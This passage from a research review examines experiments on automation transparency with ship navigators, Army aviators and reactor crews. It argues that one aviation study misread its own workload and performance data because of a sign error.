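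Poor display design does not obviously explain the delay. In an earlier companion study for the same thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they need to avoid collisions, both when they steer a ship themselves and when they supervise one. He then developed the displays in workshops with five navigators. The companion study did not test whether transparency affects workload, but it makes the experiment a fairer test of a display that suits the job.

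How much a delay matters at sea depends on how soon the ships will meet. Suppose that two ships approach head-on at 20 knots each, so that the gap between them closes by about 21 metres every second, and that the explanation adds 10 seconds to the supervisor's decision:

| Distance between the ships | Time until they meet | Share of that time taken by the extra 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 270 seconds | 4% |
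| 1 nautical mile | 90 seconds | 11% |
| Half a nautical mile | 45 seconds | 22% |

The supervisor has time to read the explanation at 3 miles, but may not have time to turn at half a mile even without reading it. The delays would also add up for someone supervising several ships, since ten decisions that each take 10 seconds longer add 100 seconds. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care with transparency in time-critical applications, which fits these results better than a general claim that transparency has no drawbacks.

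### Aviators and a panel that showed their estimated workload

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, report an experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in which transparency appeared to raise workload. The 24 participants were qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours.

The pilots used a desktop multitasking test, not an aircraft or a realistic simulator. They had to do four jobs at once: put out warning lights within 5 seconds, change radio settings when they heard their call sign, keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pump fuel between tanks to keep two of them near a set level.

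Automation could take over any of the four jobs. A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system selected a job to automate, and when it fell below a lower threshold, the system selected one to return to the aviator. With voluntary handoffs, a switch on the screen changed colour to suggest the change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the system made the change itself.

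At low transparency, which the report calls "opaque", the switches were the only sign of what the automation was doing. High transparency added a side panel that showed the thresholds and a graph of the estimated workload, and gave aviators some control over how the system made its decisions. Each aviator completed four 10-minute sessions, one for each combination of display and handoff.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload, and recommend low transparency as the default in demanding phases of flight. Their averages suggest otherwise. The following figures combine the voluntary and forced sessions, and higher scores on the performance measures are better:

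| | Low transparency | High transparency | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX after each session | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating every 30 seconds (1–10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Pupil diameter, change from rest | +9.3% | +5.6% | No |
| Heart rhythm ratio, change from rest | −18.7% | −14.1% | No |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
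| Tracking | 79.3 | 79.6 | No |
| Radio | 54.7 | 58.7 | No |
| Fuel | 80.1 | 78.4 | No |

Neither kind of rating rose, nor did pupil size. The heart measure, which compares slow and fast variations in heart rhythm, did not differ significantly. The only two significant differences were in performance, and both favoured the panel.

The report's conclusion seems to rest on a sign error. Vogl and colleagues multiplied the performance scores by −1 so that a higher number would always mean more workload. A warning-light score of 65.2 became −65.2 and the better score of 67.5 became −67.5, so the more negative number means less workload. But when they interpreted their combined analysis, they treated higher values of the reversed multitasking measure as a sign of greater efficiency, and so read the result backwards.

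The combined analysis found a significant effect of transparency across ten workload measures (p = 0.002). This kind of test shows that the displays produced different patterns of results, but only the individual measures can show which display was better. The aviators multitasked better with the panel, unless the columns in the table of averages are swapped.

The size of the multitasking effect is also a reason for caution. The display accounted for 92 percent of the relevant variation in the efficiency score, an unusually large share for one extra panel, while the scores for the four jobs barely changed. Much of the difference may come from the way the software calculates efficiency. The warning-light score is easier to interpret, and it improved by only about 2 points.

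The NASA-TLX result is more informative than most null results in this literature. The averages of about 61 are close to those for hard versions of similar tests, so the aviators were busy enough for an extra panel to overload them. Based on the reported standard deviations, the upper end of the 90 percent confidence interval would be a rise of about 4.3 points, even if aviators' ratings with the two displays were uncorrelated. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence against an average increase of 5 points or more.

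The aviators looked back at the tracking job less often when the panel was on the screen (2.9 against 3.6 on the report's measure of revisits), and they also looked back at the fuel job less often. Both differences were significant. Some of their attention had evidently shifted away from these jobs, but their tracking did not get worse, and the small drop in their fuel score was not significant.

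The panel had a mixed effect on situation awareness, which the researchers measured by sometimes freezing the test and asking questions. Aviators with the panel were better at predicting what would happen next, averaging 0.63 out of 1 compared with 0.29 without it. They were worse at questions about the current situation, such as which jobs the system had automated, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.78. Both differences were significant. Vogl and colleagues report that low transparency was better for both types of question, but their averages support this only for questions about the current situation.

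Comprehension may have dropped because the panel showed the aviator's estimated workload, while the questions were about the tasks. An aviator can see from a graph why the system is about to take over a task without being helped to remember which tasks it took over earlier.

The handoff method made a larger practical difference than the panel. Radio scores averaged 69 when aviators decided on handoffs themselves and 44 when the system decided. Aviators also understood the situation better with voluntary handoffs (0.84 compared with 0.64), so the recommendation to let them decide has good support. Among the voluntary sessions, those with the panel had a lower average NASA-TLX score than those without it (59.9 compared with 61.8) and a higher radio score (77 compared with 62). These averages come from small groups of sessions and the report does not test this comparison, so they do not establish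 that the panel helped, but they make it hard to recommend removing it.

Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that the test lacks the complexity and stakes of real missions. The pilots' flight experience may not have helped them much in reading the panel, because no cockpit has one like it. The reactor operators were also experts in their profession but new to the plant-wide agent, so practice could change the results of both experiments.

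### Ratings, time and missed events

Taken together, the experiments recorded costs in different places:

| Experiment | Where the information was | Workload ratings | Time | Missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor crews, component-level automation | Mostly in the working displays or spoken | Lower | Faster responses | Fewer |
| Reactor crews, plant-wide agent | Separate displays | No difference | No clear change | More |
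| Navigators | In the system's own display, which was the task | No difference | Longer to understand the plan | Not tested |
| Aviators | Panel at the side of the same screen | No difference | Not reported separately | Slightly fewer, or more if the report's text is right |

Workload ratings did not rise in any of the four rows, but two show a drawback to transparency. The kind of drawback seems to depend on the operator's other tasks. The navigators' job was to interpret the system, so extra reading could only slow them down. The reactor crews also had to monitor the plant, which kept running while they looked at the agent's displays. They could keep up with the agent by monitoring the plant less, which would explain why the problem did not show up in their workload ratings.

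These results fit the sensible advice to build explanations into the main display, but no one has tested the same explanation both there and on a separate display with professional operators. The reactor experiments changed the type of automation and the operator's role as well as the location of the information, and even the successful ones used some dedicated displays.

Placing an explanation centrally does not always prevent delay, since the reasoning slowed the navigators down even though they had nothing else to look at. The aviators' panel was off to one side and drew some of their gaze, but they did not clearly miss more as a result. Location probably matters most when an explanation keeps changing and another part of the job can go wrong unnoticed, as in the control room with the plant-wide agent.
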